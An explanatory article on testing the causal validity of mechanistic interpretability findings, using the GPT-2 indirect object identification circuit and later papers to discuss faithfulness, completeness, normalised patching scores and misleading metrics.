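# Testing whether interpretability findings are causally valid: ground truth, preconditions and misleading metrics

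## What makes an interpretability finding causally valid?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers try to find the parts of the network that produce a particular behaviour and describe what those parts do. Most of their findings are causal statements, such as that a component copies a name to the end of the sentence or suppresses a wrong answer. A finding is causally valid when the experiments support the causal statement researchers draw from them. This can be hard to judge because the same experiment often fits several statements of different strength.

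Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. At each position in the text, it keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, which attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) update layer by layer. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and the weights that determine how much a head takes from each position form its attention pattern. MLPs transform the information at a single position. Because both add their output to the residual stream, researchers can split the computation into contributions from individual components, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.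 An activation is any number or vector that the network computes along the way. A circuit is a subset of components, with the connections between them, that supposedly carries out a behaviour.

### Indirect object identification

A competent reader would complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) tries to explain how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this. The task, called indirect object identification (IOI), has since become a standard test case.

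Their main measure was the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the average probability of the right name was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on IOI. The gap may be due to stricter scoring, since a model can prefer "Mary" to "John" and still prefer some third word to both.

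To find out which heads matter, Wang and colleagues changed activations during a run and measured the effect on the logit difference. One such intervention is ablation, which removes a component's information. The crudest way to do this is to set the component's output to zero, but later components may rely on the average value of that output, and the researchers found the results noisy. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences of the same template that contain three unrelated names ("When Alice and Bob went to the shop, Carol gave a drink to"). This average preserves information about the grammar and the positions of the names, but not about which names occurred or whether one was repeated.

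Unlike ablation, which deletes information, activation patching copies it from one run of the model to another. The researcher runs the model on one sentence and stores an attention head's activation, then runs the model on another sentence and overwrites that head's activation with the stored one. If the output changes, the head carried something that the output depends on. Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which changes only what a head sends directly to chosen later components and keeps the other heads from passing the change along.

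Working back from the output in this way, they found a circuit of 26 heads. At the end of the sentence, three Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. (They are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and head from zero.) Four S-Inhibition Heads keep the Name Movers from attending to "John". The S-Inhibition Heads depend on heads in earlier layers that detect that "John" has appeared before. These are Duplicate Token Heads, and Induction Heads that work with Previous Token Heads. Two Negative Name Mover Heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Eight Backup Name Mover Heads copy names to the output mainly when the regular Name Movers are missing. Overall, the circuit finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left.

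### Scoring a component and a circuit

Researchers usually describe what an intervention shows about a component in terms of necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Barez and colleagues give a formula for each. $M$ denotes the behaviour metric, here the logit difference, and $S$ denotes the component or set of components in question.

$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{average } M \text{ after ablating } S}{\text{average } M \text{ of the intact model}}$$

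$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\text{average } M \text{ after ablating everything outside } S}{\text{average } M \text{ of the intact model}}$$

Specificity is the share of the total effect of ablating $S$ that falls on the target behaviour, where the total is the sum of the sizes of the effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. If an ablation lowers the target metric by 3 and each of two control metrics by 0.5, specificity is 3/(3 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 3/4. Barez and colleagues advise comparing the necessity and sufficiency scores with those of random sets of components the same size as $S$.

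The IOI results show why these definitions must be read literally. Ablating every head outside the circuit reduced the logit difference from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit has a sufficiency of 0.87. This is the sufficiency of 26 heads given a working set of MLPs, since the MLPs stayed in place and the model could not do the task at all without those after the first layer. The three Name Movers are the heads that write the answer, but when Wang and colleagues ablated them together, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because the Backup Name Movers took over. The formula therefore gives the Name Movers a necessity of 0.05. A low necessity score means that the model can manage without a component once the rest of the network has reacted to its loss, and the component may still have been active before it was ablated.

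This study provides little evidence about specificity because its criteria concern only IOI. Induction Heads are also known to continue repeated text of any kind, so ablating them would presumably damage other behaviours too.

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for whole circuits, and later work has largely adopted them. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $\mathcal{M}$ the full model, and $C$ the circuit, which is run with everything outside it ablated.

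Faithfulness asks that the circuit perform like the model, so that $|F(\mathcal{M}) - F(C)|$ is small. For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score. (Later papers often report a normalised version, the share of the full-model effect that the circuit reproduces.)

Completeness is a stricter criterion than faithfulness. Suppose a model contains two identical parallel sub-circuits, either of which can produce the answer. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of the mechanism. To test for this, researchers can remove the same parts $K$ from both the circuit $C$ and the model $\mathcal{M}$ and compare what is left. The difference $|F(C \setminus K) - F(\mathcal{M} \setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. In this example, if $K$ is the entire sub-circuit that was found, nothing remains of the circuit, but the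 model can still produce the answer through the other sub-circuit, so the difference is large.

Minimality requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary heads. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ after $K$ makes a large difference to the score, measured by $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$. Every head in the IOI circuit met this criterion, though for some the difference was as low as 1% of the original score.

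The circuit had problems with completeness. There are too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues sampled some at random, removed whole classes of heads, and searched greedily for the worst case. Random subsets and whole classes gave small differences, but the greedy search found subsets with a difference of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score. The researchers also tested a smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so ranking the two by faithfulness would favor the smaller circuit, even though it lacks known parts and random subsets were enough to show it was incomplete.

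### Four claims about the same head

A researcher who has identified an attention head can make at least four claims about it, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that the head correlates with the behaviour, which observation alone can establish. The Name Movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples). Probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property off the activations, also provide correlational evidence. But a network can encode information that has no effect on its behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy was a poor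 guide to how much the behaviour depended on the property.

A stronger claim is that changing the head changes the behaviour. Showing this requires an intervention, and the result holds for the prompts, metric and replacement values that the researcher used.

Claiming that the model ordinarily uses the head in that way requires further evidence. An intervention can put the network in a state that it never enters by itself, and the result may hold only in that state. Suppose a researcher started with a copy of GPT-2 small in which the Name Movers were already missing. Patching would identify the Backup Name Movers as the heads that supply the answer, which is true of the damaged model but not of the intact one. Hu and colleagues describe the same problem in neuroscience. If researchers suddenly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but after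 permanent damage to the region the song recovers. The sudden silencing disturbed downstream circuits, so its effect did not measure what the region itself contributes. To support a claim about ordinary use, researchers need to examine what the component does in untouched runs, insert only values that ordinary inputs produce, and check whether the intervention activates other routes.

The strongest of the four claims is that the component implements a named variable or a step of an algorithm. To support it, the description has to predict something that a rival description does not. Wang and colleagues tested two descriptions of how the S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Movers away from "John": they could pass on the name itself or the position where it first appeared. The two normally go together, so the researchers built sentences that separate them and patched in the outputs of the Duplicate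 Token and Induction Heads, which feed the S-Inhibition Heads. Outputs from sentences with an altered position signal caused at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position caused less than 8%. The position where the repeated name first appeared therefore describes what these earlier heads contribute much better than the name itself does.

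The evidence for the algorithm as a whole is more mixed. If the model works by dropping the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence in the middle ("Mary had a good day"), and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. Errors rose as predicted, but an algorithm that drops every repeated name would have no name left to output here, and the model still ranked the right one higher in more than three quarters of cases. The model therefore does more than the three steps describe. Wang and colleagues note that on these sentences the S-Inhibition Heads also attend to the second "Mary", which their analysis does not cover.

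### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels: association (does A go together with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (in this particular case, would B have been different if A had been?). Evidence at one level is not enough to answer a question at the next. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causality in interpretability, applies these levels to a language model's refusal of harmful requests.

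At the level of association, one can test whether the activations at some layer predict that the model will refuse. If they do, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may or may not help produce it. At the level of intervention, one overwrites the activations and measures the refusal rate. If the rate changes, intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but this does not establish that these activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold up against new jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying). At the counterfactual level, one takes a single prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded and asks what change in the activations would have made the model refuse.

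Joshi and colleagues use steering as a case study. A steering vector is a direction $v$ that the researcher adds to the activations $h$ with strength $\alpha$, giving $h + \alpha v$. If refusals or polite answers become more frequent as $\alpha$ grows, the vector can control that behaviour. Researchers often also conclude that the model "represents honesty" or "has a refusal variable", which is a claim about the model's own computation. Joshi and colleagues warn that $v$ may mix several concepts, that other vectors may work equally well, or that adding $v$ may exploit a shortcut that plays no part in the model's normal processing. They propose testing whether the vector still works on other kinds of text and whether it affects only the intended concept. Ideally, interventions on it should also combine with other interventions as a causal model of the concept predicts. In terms of the four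 claims, steering shows that changing the activations changes the behaviour, but it gives little evidence about whether the model ordinarily uses $v$.

Joshi and colleagues place nearly all current methods below the counterfactual level. Their example of a counterfactual question is what a model that completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have said if its layer-5 activations had been those from "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method answers such a question in three steps: inferring all the background factors behind the observed case, changing the variable of interest, and working out the consequences with the background factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues hold that activation patching performs only the second step, because the other two require a structural model (an account of which variables determine which), and researchers lack one.

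The objection by Joshi and colleagues seems too strict for raw activations. Given the weights and the prompt, the computation of the logits is deterministic and every step can be inspected, so there are no hidden background factors to infer. Rerunning the Eiffel Tower prompt with the other layer-5 activations in place shows what the model would have output with them. The researcher still has to decide what to hold fixed, and this choice matters a great deal on IOI. Patching only the direct path from a Name Mover to the output caused a large drop, while ablating all three Name Movers and letting later heads respond caused a 5% drop. The objection is stronger for concepts, because nobody has a structural model that specifies which activations count as "location" or "honesty". Without one, it is unclear what changing only that concept would mean.

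Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often papers claim more than their methods can show. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, 53.5% used language from a higher level than the experiment could support, such as "encodes" for the result of a probe. This is a rough estimate, with the primary coding done by a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, under some human oversight. Treating conventional phrases more charitably lowers the share to 47%, and when seven language models coded the same claims with the same instructions, their shares ranged from 34% to 66%. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about its scale. Its codebook puts "encodes" at the top level, but its closing checklist for practitioners treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Joshi and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

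### Is validation identification?

In causal inference, evidence identifies a causal quantity if, together with stated assumptions, it leaves only one possible answer. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a paper on disclosure, argue that interpretability researchers should state those assumptions up front, as economists are used to doing. They distinguish validation from identification because a validation metric such as faithfulness only records the result of an intervention, and concluding that this result singles out the proposed mechanism requires further assumptions. For activation patching, they name three: the circuit includes all the causal pathways, patching does not activate dormant parallel ones, and the metric captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

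An audit of ten well-known papers was meant to show that interpretability papers leave their identification assumptions unstated. The papers were chosen deliberately, not at random, and covered circuits, sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as a small number of active features), causal abstraction (matching a network to a simpler causal model) and probing. One coder recorded what kind of causal claim each abstract makes, whether the main text states identification assumptions, whether the paper tests anything that could refute the claim, and whether it offers a validation metric in place of an identification argument.

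None of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The coder judged that none had a full falsification test and three had a partial one. Five papers treated a validation metric as causal evidence without distinguishing the two, and three did so with caveats. The two that did distinguish them were critiques of validation methods.

Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders who worked separately. Here the counts need more care.

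| What the coders recorded (30 papers) | Result | Agreement between coders (Cohen's κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated section on identification assumptions | 0 of 30 | 0.26, for the whole question of disclosure |
| Validation metric in place of identification | 19 of 30 under a strict rule for settling disagreements, 26 under a permissive one | 0.43 |

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders often disagreed on whether an informal remark about limitations counts as partial disclosure, and when another coder recoded the 30 papers, agreement with the earlier disclosure codes was only 0.08. Lin and Liu therefore present 19 to 26 as a pattern rather than a measurement, and regard the zero as the robust result. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract is unlikely to show whether the paper has a section on assumptions,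 so a count near zero was almost guaranteed. The zero out of ten is better evidence because the coder searched the main texts.

Lin and Liu's thesis holds up well on IOI. A circuit with a faithfulness gap of 0.1 lacked heads that the model falls back on, and the faithfulness score did not reveal this. But their audit misrepresents the IOI paper. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads and never engaged with the worry about parallel pathways. The circuit has 26 heads, and Wang and colleagues devote a section to the backup heads, which are parallel pathways. They also tested the circuit for completeness, a criterion meant to detect such pathways, and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test. The audit nevertheless records no falsification test for this paper. Lin and Liu say that their position does not depend on prevalence, so one wrong entry does not refute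 it, but IOI is their opening example and the one on which they demonstrate their proposal.

The case also shows that the slogan's distinction is slightly misplaced. Lin and Liu count completeness among the validation metrics, but testing it also tests the first of their own assumptions about patching. A test should be judged by whether it could have come out differently if a rival explanation were true. Faithfulness could not distinguish the IOI circuit from one with missing parts. Random subsets exposed only the cruder of the two circuits, while the greedy search also found a fault in the fuller one. Even a circuit that passed would not be the only possible explanation, since different circuits can sometimes score equally well. The test also does not show what the heads compute, so Wang and colleagues needed the separate experiment with names and positions.

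Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to say so in the abstract, to name its identification strategy, and to list its assumptions in a numbered section. They also want each core assumption to come with a test, a sensitivity analysis or a statement of what would count against it, along with a discussion of how the conclusions change if it fails. They acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. The IOI paper suggests that this concern is justified, since it has no such section but tests its central assumption more severely than a list would have.

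## What must be true before an intervention score can be read?

The IOI circuit's faithfulness gap of 0.46 is small for a model that starts at 3.56, but the same gap would nearly wipe out a behaviour worth half a logit. To compare circuits across models and tasks, researchers therefore usually normalise the score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and concepts in language models, define this normalised faithfulness as

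$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the behaviour metric, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the intact model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. The denominator is the full-model effect, the amount by which the intact model outscores the fully ablated one. The numerator is the amount the circuit recovers. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means it matches the intact model.

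Suppose the empty model scores 1.0, the intact model 3.0 and the circuit 2.6. The circuit recovers 1.6 of the 2.0 points between the empty and intact models, so $F = 0.8$. The sufficiency formula of Barez and colleagues does not subtract the empty model's score, so it would give the circuit 2.6/3.0 = 0.87 and the empty model 1.0/3.0 = 0.33.

Activation patching has a matching formula:

$$R = \frac{m_\text{patched} - m_\text{corrupted}}{m_\text{clean} - m_\text{corrupted}}$$

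van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, use it to study when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, adds a citation such as "[1]" to an answer. In the clean run, the prompt includes a document that contains the answer. In the corrupted run, the document is irrelevant. The metric is the logit of the opening bracket minus the logit of the full stop. If copying one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run gives $R = 0.3$, the copy has restored 30% of the difference between the two runs.

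### The denominator

Both formulas express a share of an effect, so the effect must be large enough to divide up and must go in the right direction. Three invented cases show what happens otherwise.

| Empty model | Intact model | Circuit | Full-model effect | Recovered | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 6 |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −2.0 | −1.8 | 0.9 |

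The score of 6 comes from a circuit that raises the metric by only 0.3. In a model with an effect of 2.0, the same increase would give a score of 0.15.

The score of 0.9 is more likely to mislead because it looks normal. Here the intact model prefers the wrong answer, and ablating everything improves its performance. The circuit reproduces most of this harmful effect, so the score is calculated correctly, but anyone who sees only the 0.9 will assume that the circuit performs the task. A researcher who wants to explain why the model gets the task wrong should say so and reverse the metric's sign so that the error counts as positive.

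The effect has to have the sign that the claim predicts. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studies models that report how their own safety changed during fine-tuning. Its metric is the log probability of "safer" minus that of "riskier". The experiment pairs a model that became safer with one that became riskier, copies activations from one (the donor) to the other (the target), and then swaps the roles. The denominator, $m_\text{donor} - m_\text{target}$, should be positive in one direction and negative in the other. A negative denominator is not a problem here, because the expected shift is then negative too.

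The effect must also be clearly larger than its uncertainty. Suppose the effect of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.04, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.13. With 0.3 recovered, the ratio could then be anything above 2.3 or anything below about −10. An effect of 2.0 with the same standard error causes no such trouble, as 1.6 recovered would be between 77% and 83% of it. It is not enough for the interval to exclude zero, either. An effect of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 is five standard errors above zero, but 0.3 recovered could still be anywhere from 43% to 99% of it. (These ranges hold the recovered amount fixed. In practice it is uncertain too, and researchers should resample the prompts and recompute both parts of the ratio together.)

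The most common reason for a small effect is that the model cannot do the task. Mueller and colleagues argue that a mechanistic analysis is generally meaningful only if the model performs well on both the original prompts and the contrasting ones. GPT-2 small produced the right name on 92% of their IOI prompts, but it answered only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, 3% of grade-school science questions, and almost no addition problems correctly. They report circuit results for this model only on IOI. A model can also do well on the original prompts but fail on the contrasting ones. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 0.5B got 73% of the easier science questions right, but only 26%, about chance, when random letters replaced the labels A to D.

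But accuracy is only a rough guide to the effect. Llama-3.1 8B produced the right name as its next word on 71% of the IOI prompts, but it ranked the right name above the wrong one almost every time, and a logit difference measures that ranking. Conversely, a model could be right on every prompt by a margin of 0.01, so researchers need to measure the effect on $m$ itself.

The plain gap $|m(C) - m(M)|$ that Wang and colleagues used avoids the division, but it still requires a large enough full-model effect. If that effect is 0.05, an empty circuit has a gap of 0.05 and looks almost perfectly faithful.

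### Scores above 1 and below 0

A score above 1 means the circuit moves the metric further than the intact model does. If the full-model effect is reliable, a likely reason is that the circuit leaves out components that work against the behaviour. For example, an IOI circuit without the Negative Name Mover Heads can score above 1.

Mueller and colleagues use two scores that treat this overshoot differently. They compute $F$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot it as a curve. The first score is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The second is the area between the curve and the line $F = 1$, and 0 is best. They build circuits for the first score from the connections that raise the metric most, and for the second from the connections with the largest effects in either direction.

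Their best method overall estimates the effect of each connection from gradients. On IOI with Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, it reached an area under the curve of 3.20 and a distance from 1 of 0.04. The curve must end at 1, where the circuit is the whole model, so some smaller circuits must have scored above 3.2. The method therefore finds both circuits that score far above the model and circuits that match it almost exactly, depending on whether it keeps the components that oppose the behaviour. The 3.20 does not mean that a circuit is three times as faithful as one that scores 1. A small denominator could also have inflated it, so the raw effect should be reported too.

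The area under the curve also has a baseline above zero. A method that recovers nothing until the circuit includes every connection would still get an area of 0.25, because the two largest circuits contain 50% and 100% of the connections, and the calculation joins their scores of 0 and 1 with a straight line. Random circuits scored between 0.25 and 0.32.

A score is negative when the recovered amount and the full-model effect have opposite signs. Either the circuit or patch moves the metric in the wrong direction, or the full-model effect has the wrong sign. Yoshida and colleagues compared two designs for the small add-on module that lets a model report on itself. In the standard design, copying only the output of the fine-tuning adapter (the part that holds what fine-tuning changed) sometimes shifted the judgment away from the donor's. They infer that these activations do not consistently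 support the expected judgment. This is reasonable because they had selected pairs in which both models gave the correct, opposite answers, so the full-model effect (the denominator) is unlikely to have had the wrong sign.

Optimisation can also make an intervention overshoot. Intervening on a subspace trained to produce a desired output can have a larger effect than copying the entire activation.

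### Averaging over prompts

Researchers usually want one score for many prompts. Two obvious ways to get it are to average the ratios of recovered effect to full-model effect for each prompt, or to divide the average recovered effect by the average full-model effect. Suppose the full-model effects on two prompts are 4.0 and −0.1, and the circuit recovers 3.6 and 0.4. The ratios are 0.9 and −4, so the first method gives −1.55. The second gives 2.0/1.95, or about 1.03.

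The mean of ratios is a bad summary here because a prompt with almost no effect determines the result. Averaging before dividing is usually better because it weights each prompt by its effect. But the resulting 1.03 is also misleading, because the circuit falls short by 0.4 on one prompt and overshoots by 0.5 on the other, and the two errors nearly cancel. The mean absolute error, 0.45, would show this, as would a plot of the recovered amount against the effect for each prompt.

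Yoshida and colleagues average ratios over ten pairs of models, 50 question templates per pair and both directions of copying. Their selection of pairs makes a near-zero denominator less likely, but it sets no minimum, so a pair with a small difference between the two models could still dominate the mean. The 500 combinations of pair and template provide less evidence than 500 independent observations would, because each pair is tested on 50 wordings of a question. An interval for the average should therefore resample the ten pairs rather than the 500 combinations.

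### Repairs to the ratio

Papers have dealt with awkward denominators and scores in several ways. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, take the absolute value of the denominator. They study classifiers that detect biased news sentences, and their metric is the average predicted probability of bias for biased sentences minus the average for unbiased ones. They mask the biased wording, restore the original activations of a few attention heads, and compute

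$$\text{retention} = \frac{\Delta P(\text{circuit only})}{|\Delta P(\text{base})| + 10^{-12}}$$

The absolute value makes the score misleading when the base model's gap is negative, although Chen and colleagues say it keeps the score interpretable in that case. A circuit that perfectly copies a gap of −0.2 scores −1, while a circuit with a gap of +0.2, which does the opposite of what the model does, scores a perfect 1. Without the absolute value, the copy would have scored 1, and readers would have known it was a copy. The tiny constant prevents division by zero, but if the base gap were exactly zero, a circuit gap of 0.01 would get a meaningless score of ten billion.

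The formula also doesn't subtract the empty score, so any gap that remains after the masking counts as retained, even if no head has been restored.

Chen and colleagues also report a raw difference, called rescue, which has no denominator that could distort it. Rescue is the gap when only the circuit's heads carry the original activations, minus the gap when the circuit's heads are corrupted and all the other heads carry the original activations. For RoBERTa-large, the largest of their four classifiers, rescue under standard training stayed near or below zero at most circuit sizes. Restoring only the selected heads therefore produced little more signal than restoring only the others, and often less.

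Another repair is to clamp the scores. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the faithfulness formula to image classifiers and sets scores above 1 to 1 and scores below 0 to 0. The paper's stated reason is that a circuit should match the original model, so an overshoot should not raise the average over circuit sizes. The concern is fair, because a score of 1.4 at one size and 0.6 at another would otherwise average to a perfect 1. But clamping also turns the 1.4 into a perfect score, even though that circuit is as far from the model as one that scores 0.6. Measuring the distance from 1, as Mueller and colleagues do, penalises overshoot and undershoot equally.

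Clamping also hides the signs of a bad denominator. The circuit with a score of 6 and an effect of 0.05 would get a 1. Raising negative scores to 0 can also make noise look like success. If a useless circuit scores 0.3 on half of the images and −0.3 on the other half, its average is 0 before clamping and 0.15 afterwards. The paper includes a helpful comparison with random circuits. For the standard vision transformer, random sets of features scored 30.2% and the best method scored 94.1%. Clamping alone therefore doesn't explain the method's success, but the scale effectively starts at about 30% rather than 0.

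Mueller and colleagues' leaderboard uses a gentler version. Before averaging over tasks, it passes each score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A faithfulness area of 1 becomes 0.73, and 3.20 becomes 0.96. This prevents any single task from dominating the average and preserves the order of methods within each task. However, the result can no longer be read as a proportion, and an area of 0 contributes 0.5.

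The most common fix is to keep only the prompts the model answers clearly. To reduce variance, van Dort and Heuss restrict their patching analysis to examples with the same sentence structure in which the clean and corrupted runs have clear, opposite preferences for the next token. Yoshida and colleagues keep a pair only if both models answer correctly on all 50 templates. In the part of their benchmark that tests claims about concepts, Mueller and colleagues drop every example where the model gets the original prompt or any contrasting prompt wrong.

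Filtering prompts is often justified, because it makes little sense to look for a behaviour's mechanism where the behaviour does not occur, but it limits the claim to the prompts that remain. If the model answers 60 of 100 prompts clearly and the circuit recovers 90% of the effect on those, the circuit explains 90% of the behaviour on 60% of the prompts. On the other 40, the model may use the same mechanism less successfully or do something else, and the score cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

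In the citation study, the filter leaves out the cases that worry users, where Llama cites an irrelevant document or fails to cite a relevant one. On the remaining prompts, a component that detects relevant documents would look much like one that simply encourages citation. Van Dort and Heuss also tested their components on all the questions, scaling the components' outputs up or down. Scaling up produced more correct citations but also slightly more citations of irrelevant documents, and scaling down reduced both. This suggests that the components, taken together, at least partly control how readily Llama cites any document, relevant or not.

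Similarly, the better of the two designs in Yoshida and colleagues' study got the direction of the safety change right in 52% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the test used new models, new topics or both. Their patching results cover only pairs that the module got right in all 50 attempts, so how it arrives at its wrong answers remains open.

Filtering can produce a full-model effect even when the model lacks the ability being studied. On the multiple-choice questions about colours, GPT-2 small ranked the right letter above the other three 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If a researcher kept only those questions, the model would rank the right letter first on every one, so the average effect would be positive. The researcher could then search for the circuit behind an ability that the model does not appear to have. It is therefore important to measure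 the effect on all prompts before filtering.

### The contrast

Ideally, the clean and corrupted runs differ only in the variable the claim is about. If they differ in several variables, patching may restore the effect by carrying over the wrong one.

In one of the multiple-choice tasks of Mueller and colleagues, the model has to pick the right colour from four options. Suppose the right option is fourth in the original prompt, so the answer is D, and third in the contrasting prompt, so the answer is C. If patching in an activation from the contrasting prompt makes the model output C, the activation may have carried either the position ("third") or the letter itself. The experiment is more informative if the contrasting prompt also replaces the labels with E, Z, F and L, so that its answer is F. The two hypotheses then predict different outputs: the patched model will output C, the third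 label in the original prompt, if the activation carries the position, and F if it carries the letter.

The contrasting prompts also determine which behavior an intervention tests. Mueller and colleagues note that if the contrasting IOI prompts contain a random name, the test measures the model's preference for the indirect object over a random name, which is a different task from producing the indirect object. Their benchmark fixes the contrasting prompts for each example because scores from different contrasts have different denominators and are not comparable.

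van Dort and Heuss built their irrelevant documents from factual sentences with the same structure and the same number of tokens as the relevant ones. With documents of different lengths, every later word would sit at a different position in the two runs, and patching by position would copy activations between unrelated words.

Chen and colleagues used a less clean contrast. They replaced the words that experts marked as biased with a mask token. As they describe the dataset, experts marked these words in the biased sentences, so mask tokens should appear only there. The masking removes the biased wording but also adds a clue about which sentences were biased.

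Yoshida and colleagues avoid such problems with the text by giving both models the same input. Their models differ only in their fine-tuning adapters, but people trained these adapters for many purposes, so two adapters may differ in much besides safety.

### The token and the position

A metric computed on the wrong token can give a full-model effect of zero for a behaviour the model has. Suppose the prompt is 17 + 25, with answer 42, and the contrasting sum has answer 47. If the model treats each number as one token, the logit difference between "42" and "47" measures which answer it favours. But if the model writes numbers digit by digit, both answers begin with the token "4", so the logit difference at the first position is zero whatever the network computes. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 split numbers in this way, and Mueller and colleagues left both out of their circuit experiments on arithmetic.

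Free-form answers raise the same issue, because a judgment can be worded in many ways and appear at different points in a sentence. Yoshida and colleagues make every model begin its answer with "I became slightly" and then compare the first tokens of "safer" and "riskier". This fixes where the judgment appears, but it may also change the answer, since a model that would have reported becoming substantially safer must now continue after "slightly".

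When a metric combines the logits of two tokens, a change in the score can come from either one. van Dort and Heuss note that they cannot always distinguish components that promote the citation from components that only discourage ending the sentence. Reporting the two logits separately would help.

Chen and colleagues train a separate linear probe on the final-layer activations and read the probability of bias from it, so that all their models have the same kind of readout. Their scores therefore measure how the heads affect the probe rather than the classifiers' own output. A head that strongly affects the probe could have little effect on the classifier's decisions, and checking this would require repeating the test on the classifier's output.

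### Reconstruction error

Interventions on features also require separating the feature's effect from the effect of reconstruction error. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses features to approximate an activation $x$ as $\hat{x}$, leaving a reconstruction error $\epsilon = x - \hat{x}$. If a researcher replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ and then removes a feature, the output changes because both $\epsilon$ and the feature are missing.

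Suppose the intact model scores 3.0. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction lowers the score to 2.4, and also removing one feature lowers it to 2.2. The total drop is 0.8, but 0.6 of that comes from the reconstruction and only 0.2 from removing the feature. The model must therefore be run with the unedited reconstruction first, and that score is the proper baseline for any edit.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* limits the error by using only SAEs that leave less than 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained. This is a useful filter, but the unexplained part could still contain a small signal that the classification depends on, so the effect of the error on $m$ has to be measured directly. The paper also keeps the error as a separate node in the network it analyses. Adding $\epsilon$ back restores the original activation exactly, so an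 unedited run matches the intact model and an edit changes only the chosen feature. However, part of the computation may then run through a node that nobody can interpret. A circuit that needs the error node to be faithful is only a partial explanation in terms of features. Researchers can check how much a circuit depends on that node by ablating it and measuring how far the circuit's score drops.

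### When paths cancel

The ratio $F$ is meaningless without a clear full-model effect, but the model may still have a mechanism for the behaviour. Suppose one path through the network raises the logit difference by 2.0 and another lowers it by 2.0. Each path has a large effect, but the intact model and the empty model both score 0, so computing $F$ would require dividing by zero. If the second path lowered the logit difference by only 1.9, the full-model effect would be 0.1, and a circuit containing only the first path would have $F = 2.0/0.1 = 20$.

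In a LessWrong post from the 2023–24 winter cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, Niels and Iván describe a toy network in which removing either of two nodes ruins performance, but removing both has no effect. A third node, A, does the task perfectly. The other two always output +1 and −1, and the network adds all three outputs together. It scores 1 with both extra nodes or neither, and 0 with only one. Niels and Iván use the example to criticise the minimality test of Wang and colleagues, which all three nodes pass even though the two extra nodes can be removed together without changing the score.

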